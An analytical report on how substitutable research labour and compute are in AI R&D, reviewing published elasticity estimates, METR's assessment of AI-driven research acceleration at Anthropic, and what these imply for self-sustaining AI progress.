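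The model forecasts METR's time horizon. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. OpenAI's projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In that case, the model predicts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute keeps growing at the earlier rate. If AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. The forecast starts from a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, so the forecast dates may be too late, although a slowdown in compute could still cause a delay.

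Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers with a Cobb–Douglas function. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. This small difference doesn't show that labour is unimportant, because they assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, much more slowly than its compute has grown. Automated researchers could multiply research labour far faster, and at an elasticity of one they could make up for much of the missing compute. If labour and compute were complements, the extra labour would help less and less, and the reduction would move back towards 50 percent.

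None of the elasticities in these models comes from measurements of AI research.

| Model | Inputs that replace each other | Elasticity and its source | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model | Capital, labour and compute, in three separate functions | CES functions with values that users can change | A higher elasticity makes partial automation more useful |
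| *GATE* | Tasks across the economy | 0.61, with an upper bound of 0.83, chosen by Epoch AI | With 90 percent of tasks automated, the limit on labour rises about 2,000-fold between the two values |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Tasks within AI research | 0.61, from GATE | Even at zero, the estimated capability returns stay above 1 |
| Davidson and Houlden's simulation | Research labour and experimental compute | 1, by assumption | At 0.71, less than three years of progress fits into one year |
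| AI Futures Project | Coding labour and experimental compute | 0.87, from the forecasters' judgement | Changes the gain from coding labour, but not whether taste alone speeds up progress |
| Whitfill and colleagues | None, as compute is the only research input | None in the main model, and 1 in a variant with labour | Adding labour reduces the effect of a compute slowdown from 50 to 45 percent |

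So far, other assumptions have moved the predicted dates much more than the elasticity has. Davidson's model originally predicted that AI would match people at almost everything in 2040. With newer data on the growth of compute and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. The group's own median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers became about five years later when the group replaced its earlier model. Only about one of those years came from including experimental compute, which the earlier model had left out.

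The elasticity has little effect on the predicted date of full automation because research labour grows only moderately before then. It matters much more once AI can do all the research, when labour could grow a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. A model with the wrong elasticity can therefore predict well when automated researchers will arrive but be badly wrong about how much they will achieve.

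## Estimates from AI companies' spending

Two studies have tried to estimate the elasticity from AI research itself. One compares published AI models whose teams had different amounts of compute and talent. The other looks at how AI companies changed their mix of chips and staff as compute became cheaper.

### A test on image recognition

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected 151 models published between 2012 and 2021. Each model either named the main object in a photograph or found all the objects in a scene. The researchers estimated the compute used to train each model and measured its contribution by how far it outperformed the models then treated as the standard to improve on.

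Talent was harder to measure, so the study used a neural network trained on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the prestige of the journal or conference that published it. The network's inputs included the authors' earlier publications and citations, their funding and their institutions. The network compressed these inputs into a single number, which served as the measure of the team's talent. On papers outside the training data, this number explained more than 55 percent of the variation in citations and prestige, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

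Across both tasks, one percent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and one percent more talent with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. Compute's share of the combined effect is 0.34 to 0.37, lower than any of the weights we calculated from company budgets. At an elasticity of 0.71, a compute weight of 0.35 would raise the speed ceiling from 5.7 to about 14.

These figures assume a Cobb–Douglas function, so Besiroglu and colleagues checked whether an elasticity of one fitted the data. They added a term for how lopsided each team's mix of inputs was:

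log(progress) = β log C + γ log S + ½ργβ(log S − log C)² + year effect

C is compute, S is talent, and β and γ measure how much progress depends on each. If the inputs are complements, ρ is negative, and a team with plenty of compute and little talent makes less progress than Cobb–Douglas predicts. If they are substitutes, the team makes more progress than predicted. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of their data. The elasticities clustered tightly around one, and were slightly above one where the researchers had the most data.

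However, the difference they were looking for is small. With their combined figures for both tasks, an elasticity of 0.71 would slow progress by only about 16 to 20 percent for a team with 100 times the typical ratio of compute to talent. Their talent score also has no natural unit, as they acknowledge, so a team with twice the score may not be twice as good. They counted only the compute that trained the published model, leaving out the experiments behind it, which now use most of a leading company's research compute.

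### From a budget to an elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from prices. Their method doesn't require a measure of research progress, but it assumes that companies keep their costs as low as they can.

Let w be the yearly cost of an employee and r the price of a unit of compute. When costs are as low as possible, the last dollar spent on staff adds as much research as the last dollar spent on chips. With the CES function, this means

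αK^(ρ − 1)/r = (1 − α)L^(ρ − 1)/w

Since ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, we can rearrange this to get compute per employee:

K/L = (α/(1 − α) × w/r)^σ

Taking logarithms turns it into the equation of a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + σ × ln(α/(1 − α))

If we plot compute per employee against the ratio of wages to compute prices, both as logarithms, the slope is the elasticity of substitution. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by 41 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, doubles at 1 and quadruples at 2. Compute's share of the budget falls in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises in the third.

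The near-frontier version of the model replaces K with E, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The price of one such experiment depends on the price of compute and on the size of the company's largest training runs. If T is training compute, the equation becomes

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated both equations with a separate constant for each company, in case some companies always use more compute per employee than others. They assumed that AI systems did none of the research before 2025. They consider this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

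### Building the data

The data cover OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022, DeepMind from 2014 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each observation is one company in one year. The main regressions use 27 observations, although the years listed add up to only 25.

| Quantity | Source | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of all employees |
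| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up for each year | A year without a major model has the same training compute as the year before |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | OpenAI's reported spending ratio for 2024 holds for every company and year |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), and otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Where only salaries are known, they make up 40 percent of total pay |
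| Price of compute | Rental price per calculation for the chips each company probably used | Owning chips costs the same as renting them |

Research compute is the weakest of these, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because they had a ratio for only one company in one year and applied it to every other company and year.

### Two opposite results

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 with raw compute as the input, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. When they used near-frontier experiments as the input instead, they estimated −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

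These results imply very different gains from adding research labour. If research labour grew a thousandfold while the other input stayed fixed, and the two inputs had equal weights, research would go about 330 times as fast with an elasticity of 2.58 and no faster with an elasticity of zero.

The next table includes their checks on the results. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure how much an estimate might vary by chance. As a rough rule, the true value should lie within two standard errors of the estimate.

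| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| With a different price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

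These standard errors are probably too small. The method treats each company as a single cluster of related observations and tends to understate the uncertainty when there are only four clusters. Whitfill and Wu also ran simulations that added random errors to each variable, based on how unsure they were about it. This raised the main standard errors to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for near-frontier experiments.

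Even with these larger errors, the range for raw compute (about 1.3 to 3.9) doesn't overlap with the range for near-frontier experiments, which has an upper end of about 0.7. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. But the near-frontier result is less extreme than it looks, because it doesn't rule out the 0.7 that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing.

The data from 2020 onwards are the most relevant to today's companies but the least informative. The estimate for raw compute is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with anything from strong complements to strong substitutes.

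### Why the same data give both answers

The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages over the period, but the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. An example with round numbers shows how this produces opposite results. Suppose that in one year a company's training compute and research compute each grow fourfold, its staff doubles, and compute becomes a third cheaper relative to wages.

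| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls by a third | Rises 2.7-fold |
| Amount per employee | Doubles | Halves |
| Spending relative to wages | Rises by a third | Rises by a third |
| Implied elasticity | 1.7 | 0.71 |

In both columns, the company spends the same money, and a growing share of it goes to compute. In the raw-compute column, compute has become cheaper, so the growing share is what we would expect if compute could replace staff. In the near-frontier column, compute has become more expensive, so the growing share is what we would expect if the company couldn't do without it.

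With steady trends like these, the two elasticities always fall on opposite sides of one if training compute grows faster than its relative price falls and research compute stays a fixed fraction of training compute. The disagreement therefore results from the calculation method, and more years of similar data wouldn't resolve it.

The example also raises a doubt about the near-frontier estimate of −0.10. Since research compute is always one third of training compute in the data, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Substituting K = T/3 into the near-frontier equation gives

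ln L = σ × (ln T − ln(w/r)) + constant

Research compute has dropped out of the regression, so the estimate of σ depends on whether a company had fewer employees when wages were higher relative to compute prices, after accounting for its training compute. The estimate of −0.10 means that a 10 percent rise in relative wages went with about 1 percent more staff.

But the same equation predicts that staff should grow by σ percent for each one percent increase in training compute. If σ were zero, companies with a constant number of near-frontier experiments would have had no reason to add staff. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Anthropic increased their staff by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2022 and 2024. Either the elasticity is above zero or the number of near-frontier experiments grew, contrary to the assumption behind the data. Whitfill and Wu let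 the effect of training compute take any value, so their regression doesn't require staff to grow at the predicted rate.

### How the data could mislead

Compute per employee and the ratio of wages to compute prices both rose over the decade, so anything else that led companies to buy more compute would look like a response to prices and push the raw-compute estimate up. For instance, the discovery that larger models reliably perform better would have been a good reason to buy more chips regardless of price. If price changes caused only a third of the growth in compute per employee, the elasticity would be about 0.86 instead of 2.58.

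The long-run growth in compute is nevertheless hard to reconcile with a low elasticity for raw compute. One critic points out that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour at the frontier grew by three or four. The reply from Whitfill and Wu's side is that the ratio of inputs has to be compared with the ratio of prices, which also changed a great deal. That is correct, but at an elasticity of 0.7, a ten-thousandfold rise in compute per researcher requires compute to become about 500,000 times cheaper relative to wages, far more than it did. So either the elasticity for raw compute is higher or something other than prices drove most of the growth.

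The value chosen for the fixed ratio of research to training compute does not affect the slope in the raw-compute estimate, because multiplying research compute by a constant only shifts the whole line up or down. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a ratio above nine, but a ratio of nine in every year would give the same slope. If research compute grew faster than training compute, however, the raw-compute estimate is too low. The near-frontier estimate could be wrong in either direction, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be "badly wrong".

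A critic found a similar problem with the training figures. The paper's method implies that OpenAI's research compute over 2023 and 2024 cost only about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The reply was that the slope is still correct if the missing share of compute is unrelated to prices, but that readers should be less certain of the estimates. With a gap this large, it is hard to be confident that the share stayed constant.

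Total headcount is a poor measure of the number of researchers if companies hired more product and sales staff as they began to sell AI models. Research staff would then have grown more slowly than total headcount, and compute per researcher would have risen faster than compute per employee. This would make the raw-compute estimate too low.

Errors in the wage data could instead make the raw-compute estimate too high. Employees at AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, and one critic noted that those shares are worth hundreds of times what they were in 2017. If total pay rose faster than salaries, companies faced a larger change in relative prices than the one measured from salaries, so they responded less strongly to each percentage change than the estimate implies. DeepMind has the most reliable wage data, and its data alone give an elasticity of 2.30 for raw compute and almost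 exactly zero for near-frontier experiments. Poor wage data at the other companies is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two estimates.

### Prices that respond to demand

The method assumes that companies react to prices but don't affect them. If AI companies' own demand pushes up chip rents, compute will be expensive just when they buy most of it. If a hiring spree pushes up pay, companies will have many employees just when wages are high. Either effect would make the estimated elasticity too low. Whitfill and Wu describe a case that would make it too high, in which researchers become more productive, earn more, and can also use more compute.

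To correct for this, they estimated how much of the change in relative wages came from general pay for skilled workers in each company's area, which a single AI company probably has little influence on. This gave elasticities of 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments, close to the main results. But it doesn't correct for AI companies' effect on chip prices. For near-frontier experiments, local wages also predicted relative wages only moderately well, at about the level where economists start to distrust the method.

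Companies might not minimise their costs. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its research 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it 1.18 times as fast. On those numbers, researchers contribute about 2.5 times as much as compute at the margin, so under Cobb–Douglas the company should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. The critic thought it spent 0.28 times as much, a ninefold mismatch. The reply cited OpenAI's reported spending in 2024, when salaries cost 0.7 times as much as research compute. If the critic's guesses about speed also apply to OpenAI, that would still leave a mismatch of about 3.6 times.

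Such a mismatch could arise for several reasons. A fast-growing company may be unable to train and manage new employees quickly enough, whatever it pays them. It may get chips through a partnership instead of at market prices, as Anthropic did with Amazon. It may also buy chips now to serve customers later, or to use when AI can do more of the research. Whitfill and Wu acknowledged that slow hiring and bulk discounts could bias their estimate. If hiring couldn't keep up between 2021 and 2024, companies would have had more compute per employee than they wanted, which would raise the estimated raw-compute elasticity.

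The data also cover a period, 2014 to 2024, when compute per employee at AI companies rose. The opposite change matters for self-improvement, because if companies automate research on a fixed stock of chips, compute per researcher will fall, perhaps a thousandfold. The direction would be irrelevant if the elasticity were constant, but nobody has tested whether it is in AI research. One response to this concern was that the elasticity may well change. If it started above one and later fell below it, progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

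### Cheaper experiments and the estimate of 0.89

The most important criticism was that chip prices don't measure the price of experiments. Better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the effective price of compute has fallen faster than chip rents.

Whitfill and Wu agreed that this was a problem for their raw-compute model. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, lowered the price of compute to match, and re-estimated the elasticity, which dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but in this one compute and labour change from substitutes to slight complements. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a speed ceiling of around 300, although the estimate is also compatible with an elasticity of one, which implies no ceiling.

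There is a problem with this correction, however. More efficient algorithms reduce the price of effective compute, but they also increase the amount that each employee has. If A is algorithmic efficiency, a company minimising its costs would follow

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) × ln A + constant

Adjusting only the price gives ln A a coefficient of σ instead of σ − 1, which makes the estimated elasticity too low.

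If all the trends were steady, the drop from 2.58 to 0.89 would mean that algorithms account for roughly 65 percent of the growth in the adjusted ratio of wages to compute prices. Counting the same gains in compute per employee would add about 0.65 to the slope and bring the elasticity to about 1.5. In general, the full correction moves the estimate towards one but not past it. Cheaper experiments are therefore a reason to doubt that the elasticity is as high as 2.58, but not a reason to think that researchers and compute are complements.

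The near-frontier model doesn't need this correction as long as companies also use better algorithms to improve their largest models, because the number of near-frontier experiments then stays the same.

### Which input to believe

When Whitfill and Wu first published their results online for comment, they said they would choose the near-frontier model if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, but changed their views only modestly because the data were so poor. In the paper, they omit their preference for the near-frontier model and write that it isn't obvious which model is correct.

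The reasoning is weaker than it looks because research compute in the data is one third of training compute, so the regression controls for the same quantity that appears in compute per employee. If a company bought an unusually large amount of compute in one year for reasons unrelated to prices, training compute would account for the increase, leaving less for prices to explain. Errors in the compute data have the same effect. Both would pull the estimate towards zero even if raw compute were the right input. The drop is therefore poor evidence for the near-frontier model, though it isn't evidence against it.

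How research works would be a better basis for choosing between raw compute and near-frontier experiments as the input. If small experiments are a good guide to large models, raw compute is more sensible, and the spending data mildly favour substitutes. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, near-frontier experiments are the right choice, and the data favour complements. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the answer depends on the kind of discovery, since small tests were a fair guide to some improvements but underestimated the Transformer.

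A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings "inconclusive". They cited poor data and said that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. The answer therefore depends far more on the choice of input than on sampling error, and spending records can't show which input is right. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments would now be the best way to improve them.

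## What measured speed-ups inside AI companies say about the elasticity

AI tools are starting to add research labour at AI companies much faster than the companies can add chips, a scenario that was only hypothetical in the models in earlier sections. If we knew how much the tools had multiplied a company's research labour, and how much faster its research went as a result, we could work out which elasticity fits both numbers. Public figures for both have been available for Anthropic since November 2026.

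### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published the findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although the AI companies it evaluates give it access to their models.

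METR's list of what it saw, quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents over time. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. An economist would want many of these numbers to estimate the elasticity, but outsiders can't use them because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report of about 100 pages, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster.

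METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change.

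METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, Infobae reports, but calls that figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of these models, whose scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

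The figure for researcher uplift comes from informal Slack polls at Anthropic. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

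METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

Even if METR is right, compute and labour could still be complements, because Anthropic keeps adding chips. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year. If research labour grew 12-fold while experimental compute tripled, labour per chip would rise only fourfold. With equal weights, research output per chip would then rise 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.71 and twofold at an elasticity of one, a difference nobody inside the company would notice. The speed ceiling applies to a company whose number of chips has stopped growing, and METR didn't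 study such a company.

The result surprised METR. It had expected a marked acceleration to require remarkable growth in other inputs, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on scaling up compute (uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). The finding is therefore some evidence against very strong complementarity, at least for anyone who shared that expectation.

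### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said a month earlier that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

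If AI had tripled DeepMind's research labour, research would have become 1.5 times as fast even with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, and an index should register that. So either the uplift was small, or compute and labour are very strong complements, or the growing difficulty of finding ideas hid the gain. A later remark by Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, makes a small uplift less likely. In an interview covered by The News International in November 2026, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His remark is hard to weigh against an index, especially when the public can see neither the index nor the uplift.

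OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These figures are relevant to how far people still limit research, but they don't measure how much faster OpenAI's research goes, so we can't use them to calculate an elasticity between labour and compute.

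### From a speed-up to an elasticity

Anthropic is the only company with a public figure for both uplift and speed. The following is illustrative arithmetic, not an estimate. Suppose that AI has multiplied research labour by the reported uplift, that experimental compute has stayed fixed, and that the two have equal weights. With a speed of 1.9 and an uplift of 12, the CES function becomes

1.9 = (0.5 + 0.5 × 12^ρ)^(1/ρ)

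The solution is a ρ of about −0.93, or an elasticity of 0.52, which would make labour and compute strong complements. But this estimate changes quickly if the true uplift is smaller than employees think.

| True researcher uplift | Elasticity that gives a speed of 1.9 | Speed ceiling | Speed if the uplift doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Infinite | none | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | none | 3.1 |
| 3.6 | 1 | none | 2.7 |
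| 4 | 0.82 | about 25 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

No elasticity is consistent with an uplift below 2.8. When the inputs are perfect substitutes, the CES function is a simple average, and an uplift of 2.8 gives an average of 1.9. With a smaller uplift, reaching 1.9 would also require a contribution from something other than research labour. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, which came from code output earlier in the year, is below 2.8.

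The research speed-up also sets a lower limit on the elasticity, whatever the uplift. If the elasticity were below 0.48, even unlimited labour could not make research 1.9 times as fast. If the true speed-up were only 1.3, the lower limit would be 0.27. An elasticity of 0.3, the corrected average that Gechert and colleagues found for the wider economy, is therefore possible only if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range.

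The last column is useful because it is a prediction. If employees are right about the 12-fold uplift and the elasticity is 0.52, Anthropic has almost reached its speed ceiling, and better AI tools will hardly speed it up further without more chips. If the uplift is 3.6 and the elasticity is one, doubling the uplift would raise the speed from 1.9 to 2.7. A few more quarters of data could be enough to distinguish these cases, if someone also tracks how much compute the company adds.

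### What the arithmetic leaves out

Uplift has several meanings, and it's unclear from the polls which one employees had in mind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates them. The measure closest to research labour in the formula is serial labour acceleration, the factor by which everyone at the company would have to speed up, in everything they do, to make up for losing AI. Another measure, how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, can be much larger.

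One of Kwa's cases shows the difference. Researchers used to spend half their time coding. Now AI makes them about 23 times as fast at it, and they code for 17 percent of the week. Without AI, this week's code would take them four weeks and the rest of the work another 0.83 weeks, so they could truthfully say that AI makes them 4.8 times as fast. But they would never have written that much code by hand, and the uplift in valuable research is only 2.75.

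Randomised trials would be a better source than polls, but they have become harder to run. In the second of two trials, METR (2026) had 57 software developers list their tasks in advance, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. METR says that wider adoption of AI has made productivity on individual tasks harder to measure. Kwa adds that many developers now dislike working without AI so much that METR couldn't run this kind of trial.

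The two numbers also describe different periods. The 12-fold figure is for work with the newest internal model in October, while the index reflects research done over the preceding year with weaker tools. The median uplift in Anthropic's own March survey was 4-fold, and the answers for Claude Mythos 5 were around 6-fold. The elasticity is 0.60 if the average uplift for the year was 6-fold, and 0.82 if it was 4-fold.

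Other corrections change the figure for research speed instead of the uplift. An index of capabilities rises partly because companies use more compute for training, which AI tools don't directly speed up. If a third of earlier progress came from training compute and continued at the old rate, software progress must have become 2.35 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast. The next table applies several such corrections one at a time, with the uplift kept at 12.

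| Change to the calculation | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration | 0.46 |
| A third of earlier progress came from training compute | 0.65 |
| Half of earlier progress came from training compute | 0.78 |
| Compute has a weight of 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Researchers duplicate some of each other's work (λ = 0.6) | 0.82 |
| The true speed-up is 1.3 | 0.27 |
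| The true speed-up is 3 | 0.84 |

The growth of experimental compute is harder to account for. If it had tripled and nothing else had changed, both inputs would have at least tripled, and research would go at least three times as fast at any elasticity. Research didn't speed up that much, so some of the growth must have gone into keeping progress steady as ideas became harder to find. How much is guesswork, because there is no public data series on Anthropic's experimental compute.

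### Greenblatt's rule

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research relates uplift to speed with a simple rule:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so the elasticity is one. Greenblatt intends it for changes of less than about 30-fold and says the true function might look quite different beyond that. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. With these, doubling the speed on fixed compute would need an uplift of 2.7 or 10 respectively, instead of about 3.5.

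The rule covers only algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to them and the rest to larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of about 5.3. Anthropic's estimate is much higher. When it released Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it reported a fourfold uplift from a staff survey and estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times that, or a 40-fold uplift. Greenblatt is very sceptical, because under the rule a 40-fold uplift would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its estimate. With equal weights and Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training compute, the estimate would correspond to an elasticity of about 0.6.

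METR's findings fall between these two positions. Under Greenblatt's rule, a true uplift of 12 would make overall progress almost three times as fast. The index suggests progress is only 1.9 times as fast, which would require an uplift of 4.7. Employees may have overestimated their uplift. In the spring, Greenblatt put the true uplift at about 1.55 when the survey figure was 4. If October's answers were too high by the same factor, the true uplift would be about 4.7, which matches what the rule requires. The agreement is partly luck, because Greenblatt described the 1.55 as a low-confidence guess.

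The figures can also agree without any exaggeration. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. With an elasticity of one, a 12-fold uplift then speeds up algorithms by a factor of 2.3 and overall progress by a factor of 1.86, very close to METR's 1.9. So the same two measurements fit an elasticity of 0.52 with equal weights, and also an elasticity of one with a compute weight of two thirds and an allowance for training compute. One observation of uplift and speed can't determine both the weight and the elasticity.

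### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking a narrower question. They don't try to find the shape of the function that combines labour and compute. For a self-sustaining acceleration, it is enough to know how strongly research responds to better AI at today's mix of inputs. Their condition is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

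Cunningham and colleagues set the first term to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They set the last term to 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain an acceleration alone, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research productivity, which works out to about 15 percent a point. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity only about 1.5-fold, so the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration alone. They add that the gain per point has been increasing.

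The threshold is almost as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 percent, below the estimated response. But companies have been giving their AI agents far more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues leave out most of that growth. Including it would mean research inputs had grown faster for the same progress, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

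The calibration came out in September 2026, before METR's assessment. The November figures are weaker evidence that the loop has since strengthened than they first appear, because uplift measures labour, not total research effort. Self-reported uplift doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. That is a rise of more than 15 percent per index point if fewer than about 4.5 points separate the two models, and 9 percent if about eight points do. But at an elasticity of one with equal weights, doubling labour raises effort only 1.4-fold, so the gap would have to be little more than two points for the response to reach the threshold.

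The doubled pace doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold either. At 9 percent a point, an eight-point gain is enough to double research productivity. A self-sustaining acceleration would also have to continue with no growth in staff or chips, but Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation of METR's findings suggests that full self-improvement may be less than a year away, but the number of chips was also growing over the period being extrapolated.

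What happens to the 9 percent from here depends on the elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues note controls how fast the response of research speed to labour weakens as experimental compute becomes the bottleneck. If the uplift is 12 and the elasticity is 0.52, another one percent of labour now adds only about 0.09 percent to research speed, compared with 0.5 percent before AI tools arrived. If the elasticity is one, it still adds 0.5 percent. The company's research could therefore speed up only a little more or much more, depending on which elasticity is right.

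### Experiments and disclosures that would help

The most direct test would be for a company to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but acknowledge it would be expensive. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which is that companies choose their own mix of staff and chips for reasons outsiders can't see.

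Using AI agents instead of people would make the test cheaper. Every team could get the same experimental compute, while the number of agents varied from one to a hundred. With equal weights, the largest team should make 3.9 times as much progress as the smallest if the elasticity is 0.71, and 10 times as much if it is one, which is a large enough gap to measure. But varying labour alone could mislead, because agents also duplicate each other's work. If the elasticity is one but λ is 0.6, a hundred times the labour brings 4.0 times the progress, almost the same as with an elasticity of 0.71 and no duplication.

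To separate the two explanations, some teams would need more compute as well. Whatever the elasticity, ten times as much of both inputs should bring ten times the progress if nobody duplicates work, but only four times if λ is 0.6. The experimenters would also have to choose tasks carefully, because agents as poor at judging ideas as those that Kirgis and colleagues tested might stop making progress however much compute they had. The result would reflect the agents' weaknesses more than the elasticity.

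Ho and Whitfill suggest randomising only researchers' compute budgets and comparing how much the researchers improve the software. Small differences in budget would reveal the weight α without assuming that companies spend their money optimally. Very large differences would also reveal the elasticity, since the researchers with the least compute would fall much further behind if thinking were a poor substitute for compute.

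The survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose would cost the least. Suppose managers expected doubling either researchers or compute alone to multiply progress by 1.23, and doubling both to multiply it by 1.52. The first two answers would imply equal weights, and the third a λ of 0.6. Such answers can't determine the elasticity, but they would still be useful, because uncertainty about the weight and the duplication of effort is what made the Anthropic figures so ambiguous.

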